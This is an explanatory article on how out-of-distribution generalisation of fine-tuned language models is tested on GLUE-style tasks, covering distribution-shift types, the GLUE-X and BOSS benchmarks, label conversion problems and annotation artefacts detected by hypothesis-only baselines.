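# Evaluating whether fine-tuned language models generalise out of distribution: what test splits across GLUE-style tasks can and cannot establish

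## What does it mean to test a fine-tuned language model out of distribution?

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict words from the words around them. To make one do a particular job, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, researchers fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of that job. An in-distribution (ID) test scores the fine-tuned model on new examples from the same source and collection procedure as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test scores it on examples of nominally the same task from a different source or collection procedure. Researchers compare the two scores to judge whether the model has learned the task or only the peculiarities of one dataset. Much of the evidence comes from GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a 2018 collection of nine English tasks, and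 from other datasets for the same tasks.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Training has two stages, and the first, pretraining, uses text without human labels. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the word pieces in each sequence at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the text on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source. The corpus consisted of books and English Wikipedia and contained 3.3 billion words.

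Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained model on labelled examples of one task. Devlin and colleagues put a special marker in front of every input and used the vector C that the network computes at that position as a summary of the whole input. On top they added one new layer, the classifier head, which is a matrix W with one row per label. The product CWᵀ gives one number per label, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. Training then adjusts W and all the pretrained weights together to raise the probability of the correct label. For a task with three labels, the head adds only 3,072 weights to the larger BERT model's 340 million pretrained ones.

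This procedure needs the labelled data in three parts. Researchers adjust the model's weights on the training set, choose between versions of the model on the validation set (or development set), and report the score on the test set. Devlin and colleagues used the validation set to pick one of four learning rates and, because the larger model sometimes trained unstably on small datasets, to pick the best of several random restarts. CoLA, one of the smaller GLUE datasets, has 8,551 sentences for training, 1,043 for validation and 1,063 for testing, according to the catalogue of the TensorFlow software library.

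### The GLUE tasks and their metrics

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of tasks built from existing datasets. Four of the tasks are forms of natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Only MNLI uses all three labels; the other three use only two, entailment and not entailment. The table lists the seven datasets that matter most for OOD testing, with examples from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 model.

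| Dataset | Question for the model | Training examples | Metric | One example, with its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | NLI with three labels, on text from ten sources | 393,000 | Accuracy | A speaker from St. Louis recalls the Cardinals as "mostly a losing team" / "The St. Louis Cardinals have always won." Contradiction |
| RTE | NLI with two labels, on news and Wikipedia | 2,500 | Accuracy | Some 3,000 inhabitants of Slovenia declared themselves ethnic Italians in 1991 / "Slovenia has 3,000 inhabitants." Not entailment |
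| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | Accuracy | A sentence that praises Fincher as one "who artfully bends technical know-how". Positive |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | Accuracy and F1 | Rumsfeld: "We acted because we saw the existing evidence in a new light" / The US acted because the administration saw it so. Equivalent |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing? | 364,000 | Accuracy and F1 | "What attributes would have made you highly desirable in ancient Rome?" / A question about getting into an IT company. Not duplicate |
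| CoLA | Is this sentence acceptable English? | 8,500 | Matthews correlation | "John made Bill master of himself." Acceptable |
| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence answer the question? | 105,000 | Accuracy | "Where did Jebe die?" / A sentence ending "Jebe died on the road back to Samarkand". Entailment |

In the remaining two tasks, STS-B and WNLI, the model rates the similarity of two sentences instead of choosing a label, and works out what a pronoun refers to, respectively. Devlin and colleagues left WNLI out of their average because it is very small and oddly constructed.

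Accuracy is the share of correct answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the pairs the model marks as paraphrases really are) and recall (how many of the real paraphrases it finds). Wang and colleagues report F1 for MRPC and QQP because their labels are unbalanced, but it does little to correct for the imbalance in MRPC, where 68% of pairs are equivalent. A classifier that always answers "equivalent" would get 68% accuracy and an F1 of about 81%. CoLA uses Matthews correlation, which runs from -1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing. Papers usually multiply it by 100, so the smaller BERT model's 52.1 on CoLA means a correlation of 0.521 and isn't comparable to its 93.5 on SST-2, which is the percentage of correct answers. The overall GLUE score is still an unweighted average over tasks.

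### Why a random split measures only ID performance

Test sets are usually made by dividing one dataset at random. This guards against memorisation, since the test examples are new to the model, but not against patterns that both parts share. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, explains that when crowdworkers have to write a sentence that contradicts a given one, many simply insert the word "not". A random split spreads this habit evenly over both parts, so a model that has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever "not" appears will gain accuracy on the test set as well. That rule gives the wrong answer when a sentence containing "not" follows from the given one, as "the man is not sleeping" follows from "the man is awake".

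A dataset artefact is a regularity that predicts the label in a dataset without being part of the task. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on an artefact. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a probabilistic definition in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*. Let P₀ be the distribution that produced the dataset and P_true the true distribution for the task. A feature b of the text is biased if it carries no information about the label y under P_true, so that P_true(b | y) = P_true(b), but a model trained on data from P₀ learns to treat it as informative. The definition is clear, but P_true is hard to specify for some tasks. Film reviews have a natural distribution, but pairs of premises and hypotheses mostly exist because a researcher asked for them, and Wang and colleagues describe NLI as a task without a natural input distribution.

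GLUE also departs from random splits in some tasks. MNLI has a "matched" test section, from the same genres as the training data, and a "mismatched" one from other genres. CoLA's single test score combines in-domain and out-of-domain sentences, and Wang and colleagues noticed that the labels in QQP's test set have different proportions from those in its training set. A GLUE score therefore mostly measures in-distribution performance, but it also reflects some distribution shift.

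### Three ways in which a distribution can shift

A distribution shift means that the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y differs between training and test data, so P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y). Since P(X, Y) equals both P(X)P(Y | X) and P(Y)P(X | Y), the two datasets can differ in their inputs, in how often each label occurs, or in how inputs and labels are related.

Suppose a classifier learns from news sentences like the Rumsfeld pair in the table and then has to judge whether "How do I learn to swim?" is a paraphrase of "What is the best way to learn swimming?" The distribution of inputs, P(X), has changed, but what counts as a paraphrase, P(Y | X), has not. This is called covariate shift. Most OOD tests aim for this case because a model that had learned the task itself should perform as well as before.

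Label frequencies matter most for doubtful pairs, such as "How do I get rid of a cold?" and "How do I cure a cold quickly?" Suppose that pairs worded like this are twice as common among duplicates as among non-duplicates. In QQP, where 37% of pairs are duplicates, such a pair has a 54% chance of being a duplicate. In a collection with 20% duplicates, the chance is 33%, so the best answer changes from "duplicate" to "not duplicate" even though annotators would still label the pairs the same way. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this label shift, where P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays fixed.

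The labelling rule can also change. MRPC's annotators marked the Rumsfeld pair as equivalent, though one sentence reports what Rumsfeld said and the other asserts it as fact. Fact-checkers might well label the same pair "not equivalent". P(Y | X) would then have changed, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses the common name for this, concept shift. The terms can confuse readers, because *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a widely used taxonomy, calls the same change "label shift". Its example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara.

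What a low score means depends on the kind of shift. If training and test data give contradictory labels to the same input, it is unclear which answer would count as good generalisation, according to the taxonomy. Real datasets rarely isolate one kind of shift. For example, a classifier trained on MRPC and tested on QQP moves from news sentences to questions, from 68% positive pairs to 37%, and from one annotation project's idea of "the same meaning" to another's. The taxonomy also classifies numerous studies as "assumed shift" because they took some shift between training and test data for granted, without checking it or grounding it in earlier work.

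### From a score to a claim about learning

Suppose a paper reports 85% on an OOD test set and concludes that the model has learned to recognise entailment. This conclusion takes two inferences, first from the score on a finite set of examples to performance on a distribution, and then from that performance to what the model has learned. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, take a longer version of this chain, the "validity argument", from educational and psychological testing. It has six inferences, and each needs its own evidence. In their view, a test supplies inductive evidence of language understanding, which can be strong or weak, but never defines it.

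The score on the finite test set is valid only if the labels are correct, the metric measures the ability in question, and the model has not already been trained on the test examples. It is easy to check whether the fine-tuning data contain test examples, but often hard to check the pretraining data. When pretraining data include test examples or close copies of them, this is called contamination.

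To treat a test score as an estimate of accuracy on a distribution, we have to assume that the test examples are an independent random sample from it. Under that assumption, an accuracy p on n examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The larger BERT model's 70.1% on the roughly 3,000 test examples of RTE has a 95% margin of about 1.6 points either way, while a score of 65% on WNLI's 146 examples would have a margin of nearly 8. These margins account only for random variation in which test examples were drawn, and only for the distribution they came from. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) found that models trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, did well on freshly collected examples from the same distribution, so their old test scores had been reliable estimates of ID performance. The same models did markedly worse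 on questions about New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews.

The claim about what the model has learned needs the strongest assumption, that no rule other than the intended one would have earned the same accuracy on that distribution. On an ID test, the "not" shortcut is such a rule. Whether an OOD test excludes it depends on the kind of shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes diversity shift, where the test inputs come from a region that training did not cover, from correlation shift, where a spurious correlation from the training data changes or reverses. Only correlation shift tests a shortcut directly, and researchers build challenge sets to do this, choosing examples on which a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer. A new dataset from crowdworkers with the same instructions may well contain the same artefact, so a high score there does not rule out the shortcut.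 Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, observe that researchers nonetheless tend to read one high OOD score as a sign that the model does not rely on spurious features, and they see no a priori reason why success under one shift should carry over to another.

A low score on the new dataset shows that a model has not learned the task only if both datasets use the same labelling rule and the new examples are no harder than the old ones for a model that does know the task.

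### Why the question outlived GLUE

GLUE ended as a contest between models years ago. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an out-of-distribution extension of the benchmark, noted that more than 20 single models on the GLUE leaderboard had passed the human baseline by 2022. Fine-tuned classifiers are still used, however, because they cost little to run over large volumes of text. This is especially true of distilled models such as the widely used DistilBERT, which has 66 million weights. In distillation, a small network is trained to imitate a larger one.

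There is also some evidence that fine-tuned models are the better choice in some settings. BOSS, a 2023 suite, compared fine-tuning with in-context learning, in which a large model gets examples of the task in its prompt and its weights don't change. The suite pairs one ID dataset with three OOD datasets for each of five tasks, according to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* still relies on the finding that models fine-tuned for a domain do better when there are enough training data, and large models with examples in the prompt do better when data are scarce. Fine-tuning on the full dataset generally gave the best ID scores, while in-context learning did better on the OOD examples. The models are now several generations old, so the exact differences between the two methods will have changed. But anyone who fine-tunes a small classifier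 because it did best on ID data still has to ask how well it will do on other data.

Researchers also still use the datasets. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights on MNLI or on SNLI, an older NLI dataset, and tested them on seven others, including RTE. *aiXamine* (2025), an evaluation suite for the safety and security of large language models, measures OOD robustness partly with 9,592 sentences derived from SST-2's development set, which were paraphrased or had words substituted (such as "doth" for "do") to change their style from that of the original reviews. In November 2026, *Rethinking GA2Ms* still named BOSS and GLUE-X as the benchmarks that had advanced OOD evaluation for language.

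## How are the in-distribution and out-of-distribution test sets built?

The ID test set usually comes with the data. GLUE keeps its test labels private, so many researchers report ID scores on the validation sets instead. An OOD test set takes more work, because researchers have to find or write suitable examples and then make their labels match those of the ID dataset. Li and colleagues trace OOD evaluation to research on adversarial robustness, domain generalisation and dataset biases. That research has produced five common kinds of OOD test set.

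### Five kinds of OOD test set

| Construction | Example | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by genre | MNLI matched to MNLI mismatched | The sources of the premises | Instructions to the writers, labels |
| Pairing of existing datasets | SST-2 to IMDb or Yelp; MRPC to QQP | Text, length, annotators, label frequencies, often the labelling rule | The name of the task and, roughly, the labels |
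| Challenge set | HANS for NLI, PAWS for paraphrase | How well a particular shortcut predicts the label | The task, with its labels sometimes merged |
| Adversarial collection | ANLI | The text, and which examples get in: those that fooled a model | The format and the three labels |
| Contrast set | A test example with a few words edited | Those words and, with them, the label | Source, subject, style and length |

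Splitting by genre changes the least. MNLI's training data and matched section come from the same five of its ten text sources, and the mismatched section comes from the other five. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for both sections under the same instructions, so a difference in score comes almost entirely from the change of genre. Both sections also share the writers' habits, such as putting "not" into contradictions, so the mismatched section can't expose a model that relies on them. The change of genre seems to matter little too. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, distilled small models from larger ones using 5,000 to 50,000 MNLI examples. In nine of their ten comparisons, the small model did slightly better on the mismatched section than on the matched one.

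Most OOD tests pair two existing datasets. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced BOSS, lists several earlier studies that trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, a collection of whole film reviews. Another trained on IMDb and tested on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Going from SST-2 to IMDb changes the length of the text but keeps the subject, while going to Yelp, where customers review businesses, changes both. Pairing datasets takes little work, but nobody designed the two to differ in only one respect. MNLI's premises average 20 words, while those of ContractNLI, an NLI dataset of legal contracts, average 1,674. If a model trained on MNLI does badly on contracts, the cause could be the legal language, the length or the labelling rule.

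HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen generated from sentence templates in 2019, tests whether NLI models predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. A typical pair would have the premise "The judge was thanked by the lawyers" and the hypothesis "The judge thanked the lawyers", which doesn't follow. Half of the HANS examples are entailments, so a model that relies only on word overlap gets 50%. PAWS, from the same year, tests for a similar shortcut in paraphrase detection. Its sentence pairs share nearly all their words, like "the night train from Oslo to Bergen" and "the night train from Bergen to Oslo", but only some of them are paraphrases.

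In adversarial collection, people write examples to fool a model. For ANLI (Adversarial NLI, 2020), writers received a premise and a target label and tried to write a hypothesis that the current model would misjudge. Other people checked the labels. The researchers then trained a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and repeated the process for three rounds in all. The resulting test set has 3,200 examples. Because each example was included after a model failed on it, a similar model's low score partly reflects how the examples were selected. Yang and colleagues left such datasets out of GLUE-X because they saw them as testing robustness and stability more than generalisation. Yuan and colleagues wanted an adversarial dataset for every language-understanding task in BOSS. They found none for toxic comment detection, so they made one by using an automatic attack to insert typos and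 distracting sentences into comments. Three annotators removed comments that no longer made sense or no longer fitted their label.

Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets in 2020. To build one, someone who knows the task changes a few words in ordinary test examples so that the correct label changes too. For example, "The film is every bit as funny as its trailer" might become "The film is nowhere near as funny as its trailer". A model that relies on the subject or the word "funny" gives both sentences the same label and gets one of them wrong. The style changes in *aiXamine* instead keep the label while altering the wording. It is debatable whether a contrast set is OOD, because each edited sentence could easily have occurred in the original dataset and only the proportion of such close pairs is unusual.

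### GLUE-X: new test sets for the old training data

GLUE-X builds its out-of-distribution test sets mainly by pairing GLUE tasks with other datasets that have the same types of label. Yang and colleagues kept GLUE's training data and metrics for eight tasks, all except the tiny WNLI.

| Trained on | Tested out of distribution on (number of examples) |
|---|---|
| SST-2 | Reviews from Amazon (4 million), Yelp (598,000), Flipkart (205,041) and IMDb (50,000) |
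| MNLI | MNLI mismatched (9,832), SNLI (570,152), SICK (9,840) |
| RTE | SciTail (26,527), HANS (60,000) |
| QNLI | NewsQA, converted to QNLI's format (119,525) |
| MRPC | QQP (404,276), Twitter (16,777) |
| QQP | MRPC (4,076), Twitter (16,777) |
| STS-B | SICK (9,840) |
| CoLA | Grammar Test (304,277) |

Yang and colleagues report 15 out-of-distribution datasets, but their list has 16 pairings of 14 different datasets. Zhang, Yang and Zhou, who run the project's code repository, also count 14.

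The test sets are so large because GLUE-X uses nearly all the available labelled data, including other datasets' training sets. MRPC has only about 3,700 training examples, so its 4,076 test examples in GLUE-X must include them. The large size almost removes sampling error. At 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error on the Yelp reviews is less than 0.1 percentage points. But including training sets also means that GLUE-X can't fairly test a model already trained on several of these datasets, as is now common for general-purpose models.

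For each task, Yang and colleagues average results across the OOD test sets into a single score, which can hide large differences between the sets. The RTE score combines SciTail, which turns school science questions into NLI pairs, with HANS, a challenge set designed to test for one shortcut. The MNLI score includes the mismatched section, where models' accuracy usually drops very little.

Yang and colleagues also measured human performance under similar conditions. Annotators read instructions and a few examples from the ID dataset, then labelled 1,000 examples from each OOD dataset. The human scores therefore include the effect of switching from one dataset's conventions to another's.

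To describe how far apart the datasets are, Yang and colleagues measured the overlap in vocabulary and a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They passed samples of sentences from both datasets through a pretrained model, RoBERTa, and compared the resulting vectors with a similarity function k. In simplified form,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where x and x′ are different sentences from one dataset and y and y′ different sentences from the other. If sentences are as similar across the datasets as within them, the result is close to zero. Yang and colleagues found that models lost more accuracy where the shift was larger. However, they used these measures to describe the pairings and not to choose them. Yuan and colleagues object that GLUE-X mostly contains datasets that were already popular, with no systematic rule for selecting them.

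### BOSS: choosing datasets by rule

BOSS is an attempt at such a rule. Its code repository, *ood nlp*, lists three principles: the ID dataset should teach a model enough to handle the task, the datasets for a task should come from diverse distributions, and the shifts should be challenging. Yuan and colleagues collected candidate datasets for each task and chose a large, varied one as the ID dataset. They then removed candidates too similar to it or to each other. Finally, they trained a model on the ID dataset, tested it on the remaining candidates and preferred those on which it lost the most accuracy. A later section discusses how this last step affects the interpretation of a drop in accuracy.

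They measured similarity with SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Averaging the vectors of all texts in dataset A gives a centre μ_A. The similarity of A and B is the cosine of the angle between their centres, multiplied by 100:

s(A, B) = 100 × (μ_A · μ_B) / (‖μ_A‖ ‖μ_B‖).

A dataset scores 100 with itself, and unrelated datasets can score around zero or slightly below.

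For sentiment, the candidates were Amazon, DSC (also Amazon reviews), DynaSent, IMDb, SemEval, SST and Yelp. Yuan and colleagues chose Amazon as the ID dataset for its size and its 29 product categories. They kept only reviews with one, three or five stars, as negative, neutral and positive, and sampled 10,000 of each for training. SST and IMDb both consist of film reviews and have a similarity of 84.62, so the suite needed only one of them. To choose between them, Yuan and colleagues tested a T5 model trained on the Amazon reviews (T5-large according to the captions, though the text mentions T5-base). It scored 90.94% on Amazon's own test set, 92.69% on IMDb and 75.16% on SST. They kept SST because the model's score did not drop on IMDb. The other two OOD datasets are SemEval, a set of tweets on which the model scored 49.90%, and DynaSent, on which it scored 47.38%. According to *Robustness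 in Large Language Models*, DynaSent's creators used adversarial methods to produce sentences that ordinary sentiment models would misclassify.

The choice was less clear for NLI. MNLI became the ID dataset because it is large, has three labels and covers both written and spoken English. Seven other datasets remained as candidates for the OOD sets.

| Candidate | Text | Labels | Similarity to MNLI | Accuracy of T5 trained on MNLI | In BOSS? |
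|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | Synthetic, based on MNLI | 3 | 85.23 | 63.32 | Yes |
| CB | News, fiction and conversation | 3 | 68.11 | 63.40 | No |
| SNLI | Photo captions | 3 | 47.42 | 87.32 | No |
| DocNLI | News and Wikipedia | 2 | 34.91 | 75.67 | No |
| ANLI | Adversarial | 3 | 16.27 | 36.19 | Yes |
| ContractNLI | Contracts | 3 | 3.62 | 37.06 | Yes |
| BioNLI | Biomedical abstracts | 2 | 2.28 | 77.63 | No |

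Yuan and colleagues excluded CB and SNLI as too similar to MNLI, but kept WANLI, the most similar of all, because it was built from MNLI and so was expected to be similar. They made the same exception for adversarial datasets derived from an ID set. AdvQA, which people wrote to defeat question-answering models trained on SQuAD, has a similarity of 96.29 to SQuAD and is in the suite, while Natural Questions, at 73.5, is not. The exceptions are sensible if the aim is to include difficult examples, but they mean that BOSS doesn't require every dataset to have low similarity. WANLI and CB also differ by less than a tenth of a point in accuracy.

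Yuan and colleagues also set no fixed cut-off for similarity. They considered 47.42 too high for an NLI dataset but accepted 73.76 for a named-entity recognition dataset. The two scores are not quite comparable, because for NLI they used a version of SimCSE trained without labels. The usual version was trained on NLI data, which could have distorted the comparison of NLI datasets.

A more basic limitation is that the similarity score depends only on the average content of the texts. Two datasets with the same centre can have very different spreads, which MMD can detect but this score can't. For NLI, Yuan and colleagues passed only the premises to SimCSE. Two datasets with the same premises would therefore score 100 even if their hypotheses came from writers with completely different habits, and those habits produce the "not" shortcut. Neither measure uses the labels, so both compare only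 the inputs, P(X), and can't show whether two datasets use the same labelling rule.

### Making the labels match

Datasets that share a task can rarely be used together without converting some labels. The simplest conversion is to merge labels. HANS has only two, so a researcher who tests an MNLI model on it has to treat "neutral" and "contradiction" as one label, "not entailment". The researcher can merge them before or after picking the most probable label, and the order can change the answer. Suppose the model gives entailment a probability of 40%, neutral 35% and contradiction 25%. The most probable of the three labels is "entailment", but "not entailment" wins with 60% if the neutral and contradiction probabilities are added first. Yang and colleagues avoided this decision by pairing HANS with RTE, which has only two labels.

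The number of labels also affects how hard a dataset is, because random guessing gives 50% accuracy with two labels and 33% with three. In BOSS, IMDb has two labels and DynaSent has three, so the gap between their accuracies, 92.69% and 47.38%, exaggerates the difference in difficulty. We can correct for guessing with (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where a is accuracy and k is the number of labels. Random guessing then scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. The corrected scores are 0.85 for IMDb and 0.21 for DynaSent, which is still a very large gap. The correction matters more for NLI. Accuracy was 12 points higher on DocNLI, which has two labels, than on WANLI, which has three, and Yuan and colleagues dropped DocNLI because it showed too little degradation. The corrected scores are 0.51 for DocNLI and 0.45 for WANLI.

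Neutral examples can make an even bigger difference in sentiment analysis. GLUE-X tests SST-2 models on reviews labelled positive or negative, as in SST-2. Yang and colleagues report that T5-large drops from 95.41% on SST-2 to an average of 93.83% on the four OOD sets. In BOSS, which trains on Amazon and tests on SST with a neutral class in both, the drop is almost 16 points. The T5 model in BOSS got only about half of the SemEval tweets right, while Kannangara and Dutta's small models, trained on SST-2, scored about 89% on a SemEval set. An SST-2 model can't answer "neutral", so a fair test has to leave the neutral examples out. The training data and models also differ, and perhaps the edition of SemEval, so the neutral class may not account for the whole gap. Still, a claim about how well sentiment models generalise is hard to interpret without the number of labels.

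Some conversions turn a scale into categories. In SICK, people rated how similar two sentences were, and the average rating can be a fraction. Yang and colleagues rounded these ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 4, which made the task a choice between five classes. Pairs rated 2.4 and 2.6 get different labels, while pairs rated 2.6 and 3.4 get the same one. A model can therefore be marked wrong for a small error near a boundary and right despite a larger error within a category.

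GLUE-X uses MRPC and QQP as OOD test sets for each other, although their paraphrase labels have the same names but different meanings. It also scores both by averaging accuracy and F1, which depend on the proportion of positive pairs. A classifier that always answers "equivalent" averages 74.5 on MRPC but 45.5 on QQP (accuracy 37, F1 54), a fall of 29 points. Real models do much better than this classifier, but part of any fall from MRPC to QQP may also come from the different proportion of positive pairs.

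A dataset built for one task can also be used to test another. PAWS is a paraphrase dataset, but it can serve as an NLI test if we read "paraphrase" as entailment and "not a paraphrase" as non-entailment. The first mapping is safe because two sentences that mean the same thing entail each other. The second can fail because a sentence can entail another without being a paraphrase of it. For example, "Ines moved from Porto to Lyon in May" entails "Ines moved from Porto to Lyon", but the two aren't paraphrases. This is less likely in PAWS pairs with swapped words, of which there are many, but the labels don't rule it out. The labels also don't show whether a pair that is not a paraphrase should count as neutral or as a contradiction in MNLI's terms.

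The boldest conversion in GLUE-X is the Grammar Test, which Yang and colleagues made from multiple-choice questions in school English exams. A sentence filled in with the correct answer counts as acceptable, and one filled in with a wrong answer counts as unacceptable. One of their unacceptable examples is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." The mistake is at least as much logical as grammatical, and exam questions about vocabulary could produce sentences that are grammatical but don't fit the context. Human annotators, who had seen examples from CoLA, reached a Matthews correlation of only 59 on this test, so a model's low score is weak evidence that it hasn't learned CoLA's task.

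### Where OOD begins

Researchers disagree about how different a dataset has to be to count as OOD, most clearly in the case of MNLI's mismatched section. Yang and colleagues count it as OOD, Yuan and colleagues left it out of BOSS because it was too similar to the matched section, and Kannangara and Dutta report results on it but label them ID. All three positions are defensible. The mismatched section comes from different sources than the training data, so it is OOD by the formal definition that Kannangara and Dutta themselves give, P_train ≠ P_test. But that definition would also make almost any two datasets OOD relative to each other, and in practice researchers reserve the term for shifts they expect to matter.

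Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that natural-language datasets in general, including MNLI, describe their task only in broad terms. Even when training and test examples come from the same dataset, there is no formal guarantee that they belong to the same distribution. To compare fine-tuning with in-context learning, they therefore used artificial languages. A grammar assigns a probability to every string of symbols, and a string belongs to the language if its probability is greater than zero. This makes the boundary between ID and OOD exact. However, these languages have syntax but no meaning, and nobody can write such a grammar for natural text such as film reviews.

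Pretraining makes the boundary still harder to draw. Kannangara and Dutta define OOD data as coming from a distribution that the model has not encountered at any stage of training, which would include pretraining. By that standard, a film review from the web may not be OOD for any recent model. Some researchers simply assume that their test data is OOD. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly makes this assumption about both of its OOD datasets for the models it covers. Stating the assumption is better than leaving it implicit, but the meaning of a high score remains unclear.

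### Choosing test sets today

Kannangara and Dutta's study is a good example of how researchers choose test sets in 2026. It covers four tasks, each with one ID dataset and two OOD datasets. For NLI, they train on MNLI and test on HANS and SNLI. For sentiment, they train on SST-2 and test on Yelp reviews and CR, a collection of customer product reviews. All of these datasets are at least seven years old. Most of the pairings would fit into GLUE-X, and neither of the NLI test sets is in BOSS. Researchers still use familiar datasets despite the effort that went into a selection rule, but this makes their results comparable with earlier work.

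The NLI pair consists of SNLI, an ordinary second dataset whose hypotheses, like MNLI's, were written by crowdworkers, and HANS, a challenge set. Kannangara and Dutta's small models, trained by standard distillation, got about 82% on MNLI and 78% on SNLI but only 52% on HANS, close to the 50% of a model that always trusts word overlap. Their new method gives more weight to training examples on which the large model's predictions stay stable when the text is paraphrased. It improves average OOD accuracy for NLI by 4.34 points over standard distillation. This average covers two model families and two test sets, and a little over half of the total gain comes from one of the four combinations, a DeBERTa model on HANS, which improved by 9 points. The gains on SNLI were between 2 and 3 points. If the two OOD sets had been SNLI and MNLI's mismatched section, the average gain would probably have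 been much smaller.

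## What can a model exploit in the training data instead of learning the task?

The small models that scored 82% on MNLI and 52% on HANS had evidently learned something that works on MNLI but fails elsewhere. Two regularities in NLI data could account for much of this. Some words in the hypothesis predict the label, and a hypothesis that only repeats words from the premise is usually entailed. A model can use both regularities without working out whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

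### How artefacts arise

For SNLI and MNLI, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) gives an example with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The entailed hypothesis was "There are at least three people on a loading dock", the neutral one was "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", and the contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". All three labels are correct, but each hypothesis also follows a simple formula: making the premise vaguer, adding a purpose or inserting a negation.

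When workers write thousands of hypotheses in the same few ways, a model can often guess the label from the wording. Gururangan and colleagues found that "animal" and "outdoors" point to entailment in SNLI, probably because workers replaced words like "dog" and "beach" with more general ones. "Sleeping" points to contradiction because it rules out almost any activity in a photo caption. So does "cat", probably because many of the photos show dogs. Length is also a clue, since the median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, which gave a caption about two running dogs and example hypotheses about "animals outdoors" and puppies with a stick to catch. However, none of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradictions, so a model couldn't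 identify most of them from any single word.

These patterns may not hold in other text. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, negation words go with contradictions in crowdsourced NLI data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) also finds words that give away the label in three NLI datasets written by language models instead of crowdworkers. For example, "There" at the start of a hypothesis points to entailment in these datasets but not in SNLI.

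Artefacts can arise even when nobody writes examples specifically for the dataset. QQP consists of questions that people asked on Quora, and its non-duplicates are mostly pairs of related questions in different words. Zhang, Baldridge and He found in *PAWS* (2019) that about 1,000 QQP pairs contain exactly the same words in a different order, and that 80% of these are paraphrases. Training on QQP therefore does little to make a model use word order.

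### Testing a model without the premise

The simplest way to look for give-away words is to train and test a classifier on hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. This is called a hypothesis-only baseline. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a version in which ELECTRA, a pretrained model, is fine-tuned as usual except that the input is only the hypothesis. If the hypothesis contained no information about the label, this classifier could do no better than always choosing the most common label.

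In 2018, two groups independently found that a classifier given only the hypothesis, without the premise, can predict the label much more accurately than always guessing the most common one. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier whose only input is which words and pairs of neighbouring words occur in a text. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI, where guessing the most common label would get 34.3%. On MNLI, it got 53.9% on the matched section and 52.3% on the mismatched one, against about 35% for the most common label. The two MNLI scores are close because the hypotheses in both sections reflect the same writing habits.

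Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural network on ten NLI datasets, giving it the hypothesis without the premise. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them and reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI. The relative gains over that baseline were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the only two of the ten for which people had written the hypotheses. But the network also reached 86.6% on a dataset that researchers had generated from templates with little human involvement, higher than the best published result with the premise, 80.6%.

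Newer models can still exploit the artefacts. In December 2025, Román Jaimes, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained a small ELECTRA model on SNLI twice. It scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone, while chance is 33.3%. Some of the 61.6% will be lucky guesses. A model that knew the label for 42% of the examples and guessed the rest would get about the same score.

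### What the baseline implies about the full model

Román Jaimes argues that the baseline for NLI should be 61.6%, the hypothesis-only score, rather than 33.3%. This is reasonable, since a model can reach 61.6% without doing the task. He adds that any accuracy between the two figures probably comes from spurious correlations, but this doesn't follow for a model that sees both sentences. Such a model may get the labels by comparing the sentences, even when it could have predicted them from the hypothesis alone.

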